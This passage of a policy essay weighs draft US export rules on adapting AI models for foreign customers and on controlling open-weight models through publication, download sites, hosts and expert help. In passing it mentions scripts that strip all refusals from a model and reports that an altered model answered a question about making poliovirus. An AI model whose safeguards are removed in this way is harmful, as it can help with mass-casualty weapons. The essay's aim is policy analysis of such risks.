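Only the end-use rule can stop it, and only if the government has named the ministry. BIS's 2024 proposal shows why that condition matters. It would have required a licence to send products on the Commerce Control List to police or security bodies in countries under an American arms embargo or similar measures, but a hosted model is not on that list. Its rules on Americans' services applied only to bodies that BIS had individually marked on its Entity List. An American provider could therefore have tuned the model for an unmarked ministry in an embargoed country, or for any ministry in a friendly one.

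The drafters could add a purpose to the rule, such as identifying people because of their political activity. On paper, the rule would then cover friendly governments too. SIPRI suggests something similar, expanding military end-use controls to high-risk users who might employ AI models in serious human rights abuses. But the provider would have to judge whether the ministry was looking for peaceful protesters or for people planning violence, and the ministry would say the latter. Officials reviewing an application would have better information than the provider, but they might also have reasons to please the ministry, as Israel did when it approved exports of Pegasus.

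The identity check in the provider duty would at least create a record that an interior ministry had bought a tuned model. Investigators of FinFisher and Intellexa spent years trying to find out who sold what to whom.

### The hospital, the academic and the religious ministry

All four drafts leave most ordinary adaptation uncontrolled, largely because "listed help" is a narrow term. A rule about safeguards in general would have applied to the hospital, since its toxicologists want fewer refusals.

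The tools entry could still cover it by accident. The easiest way to stop a model refusing questions about lethal doses may be a script that removes every refusal, including those about nerve agents. The engineer would need a licence if she wrote that script privately, but not if she downloaded a similar one from a public website. The rule would push her towards the public tool, with no gain in safety.

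The tools entry wouldn't restrict the academic, because she publishes her code, but a rule copied carelessly from the existing one on support might. The existing rule exempts published information only in its provisions on chipmaking, so an American who knows that a publication will help a weapons programme can't rely on the exemption. A new end-use rule should apply the exemption throughout, or cover only work done for a particular customer. Either change would also help the rule survive a free-speech challenge.

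Under the provider duty, the religious ministry would get its model after an identity check and a test for accidental damage to its refusals. But the ministry might dislike having an American company inspect its training examples and keep records for American officials. Lawfare reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". Each new condition on American services makes those models more attractive, and a ministry that switches to one has no provider to test the result.

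A ministry of religious affairs that ran a morality police force would also count as a foreign-security end user under BIS's 2024 definition, because the force can arrest people. If the government had named the ministry, the wine advice would then need the same review as the surveillance system. That seems excessive for the wine advice, although the morality police might find other uses for a tuned model.

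### What suppliers would have to know

Under the tools entry, an engineer has to know what a piece of software was designed to do and whether anyone has published it. She can usually find out both before she sends it.

Under the model entry, the only thing a provider would need to know about a customer is whether it is foreign. It would also need the model's score on two government tests and the score of the best open-weight model on the day of the sale. A mistake could be expensive, because civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault. The government could make compliance much easier by publishing a list of the models that need a licence and updating it every few months. The provider would still have to know which customers were foreign. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

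The end-use rule requires the least paperwork from honest suppliers, but it is also the easiest for dishonest ones to evade. It works badly for anonymous sales, because a provider with a million foreign accounts can't know what each customer intends. In practice, the rule would apply to large contracts, where the supplier and customer talk to each other.

The provider duty requires the most knowledge, but the provider already has much of it because it holds the training examples, runs the job and keeps the resulting model on its own servers. It usually lacks proof of the customer's identity. Checking this is routine for a large company, as it is for banks. A small host might stop serving foreigners altogether, which would hurt the hospital and the ministry of religious affairs much more than it would hurt an intelligence service with forged documents.

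### Where controls can still reach open-weight models

None of the drafts covers the last case. The volunteer has published the altered model, so the regulations exclude it, and the person who downloads it doesn't deal with a supplier. The risk is real. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a researcher asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and that it answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

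Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, also co-wrote the warning that export rules could hinder biosecurity testing. The table supports the first claim. Whether the second is right depends on which points a government can control, and there are at least four candidates.

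**Publication.** A government could require a licence before a developer releases the weights, which is the last point at which one company controls every copy. This would be the most drastic step, because the developer can't check who downloads a public file. An earlier Just Security article on software bans argues that requiring such checks would destroy the core of open access. The licence rule would bind only developers in countries that adopted it, so it would not cover Moonshot and DeepSeek unless China agreed.

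**Download sites.** MacCarthy points out that people who want a banned model would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. Removing altered models from the main sites would make them harder to find, and some casual users would give up. But a determined user could still get the same file from a foreign site or a friend, and a single leak would be enough to make it available. An export control would also first have to narrow the published exclusion.

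**Hosts and chips.** The best open-weight models are easier to control this way because they are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs at least 18 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. Few individuals own that many, and a duty on cloud companies to refuse models without safeguards would affect anyone who rents. But 18 chips is far below the November rule's threshold of about 760, and a much lower threshold would cover thousands of ordinary businesses. The host also may not know which model a customer is running. Smaller models with 8 or 70 billion parameters need far less hardware, so this control would do little about them.

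**Expert help.** The end-use rule covers Americans who adapt open-weight models for named foreign services. It may be the easiest of the four to defend legally, and it affects the fewest people, since most users who want to remove a model's refusals can do so without an expert.

Hosts look like the most promising place to apply the control for the largest models, as long as those models remain too big to run at home. A Just Security article of August 2026 is more sceptical, and questions whether the assumptions about chokepoints behind a decade of US technology policy are still useful.

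### Would domestic rules do better?

All four drafts concern foreigners, so an American who wants help with a pathogen could use an altered model, or persuade a provider to reduce its safeguards, without breaking any of them. If safeguards prevent serious harm, critics can reasonably ask why the law should require them only for customers abroad.

Some of those critics want the government to regulate the models themselves. MacCarthy proposes mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models. Models that fail would be banned, and compliance would be a condition of selling in the United States. In a June 2026 essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein contrasts this with the "standardless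 export letter" that Anthropic received the same month. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the letter was a domestic licensing decision in disguise, because officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing Fable from everyone.

Others would spread the duties more widely. The software developer Dries Buytaert proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the step it controls: developers for testing and release, download sites for showing where a model came from, product builders for what it can access, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers focus on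 the companies that provide access and abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

This objection seems right for the public version of a hosted model. A domestic law could require Fable's classifiers to meet a published standard, and they would protect people in Toronto as well as in Texas. The provider would not need to check users' nationality, and no court would have to decide whether a prompt from Canada is an export.

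The reply is stronger for versions with reduced safeguards. Defenders and researchers need such versions, so a domestic law can't simply forbid them, and somebody has to decide which foreign organizations may have one. If the domestic law makes that decision, it is in effect an export control. The reply is also stronger for services to foreign governments, because a safety law written to protect Americans from pathogens and hackers would not obviously stop a provider from helping an interior ministry find protesters in its own capital.

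Supporters of export controls can also cite the practical advantage that these laws already exist, while a mandatory federal safety review does not. But officials' reliance on existing law is also how Anthropic ended up with an order that had no stated standard.

Neither kind of law covers a foreign company that alters a Chinese model for a foreign client. To fill this gap, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where both governments have something to lose. A domestic standard might help, because American negotiators would find it hard to ask China to keep safeguards on its open-weight models while the United States required none on its own.
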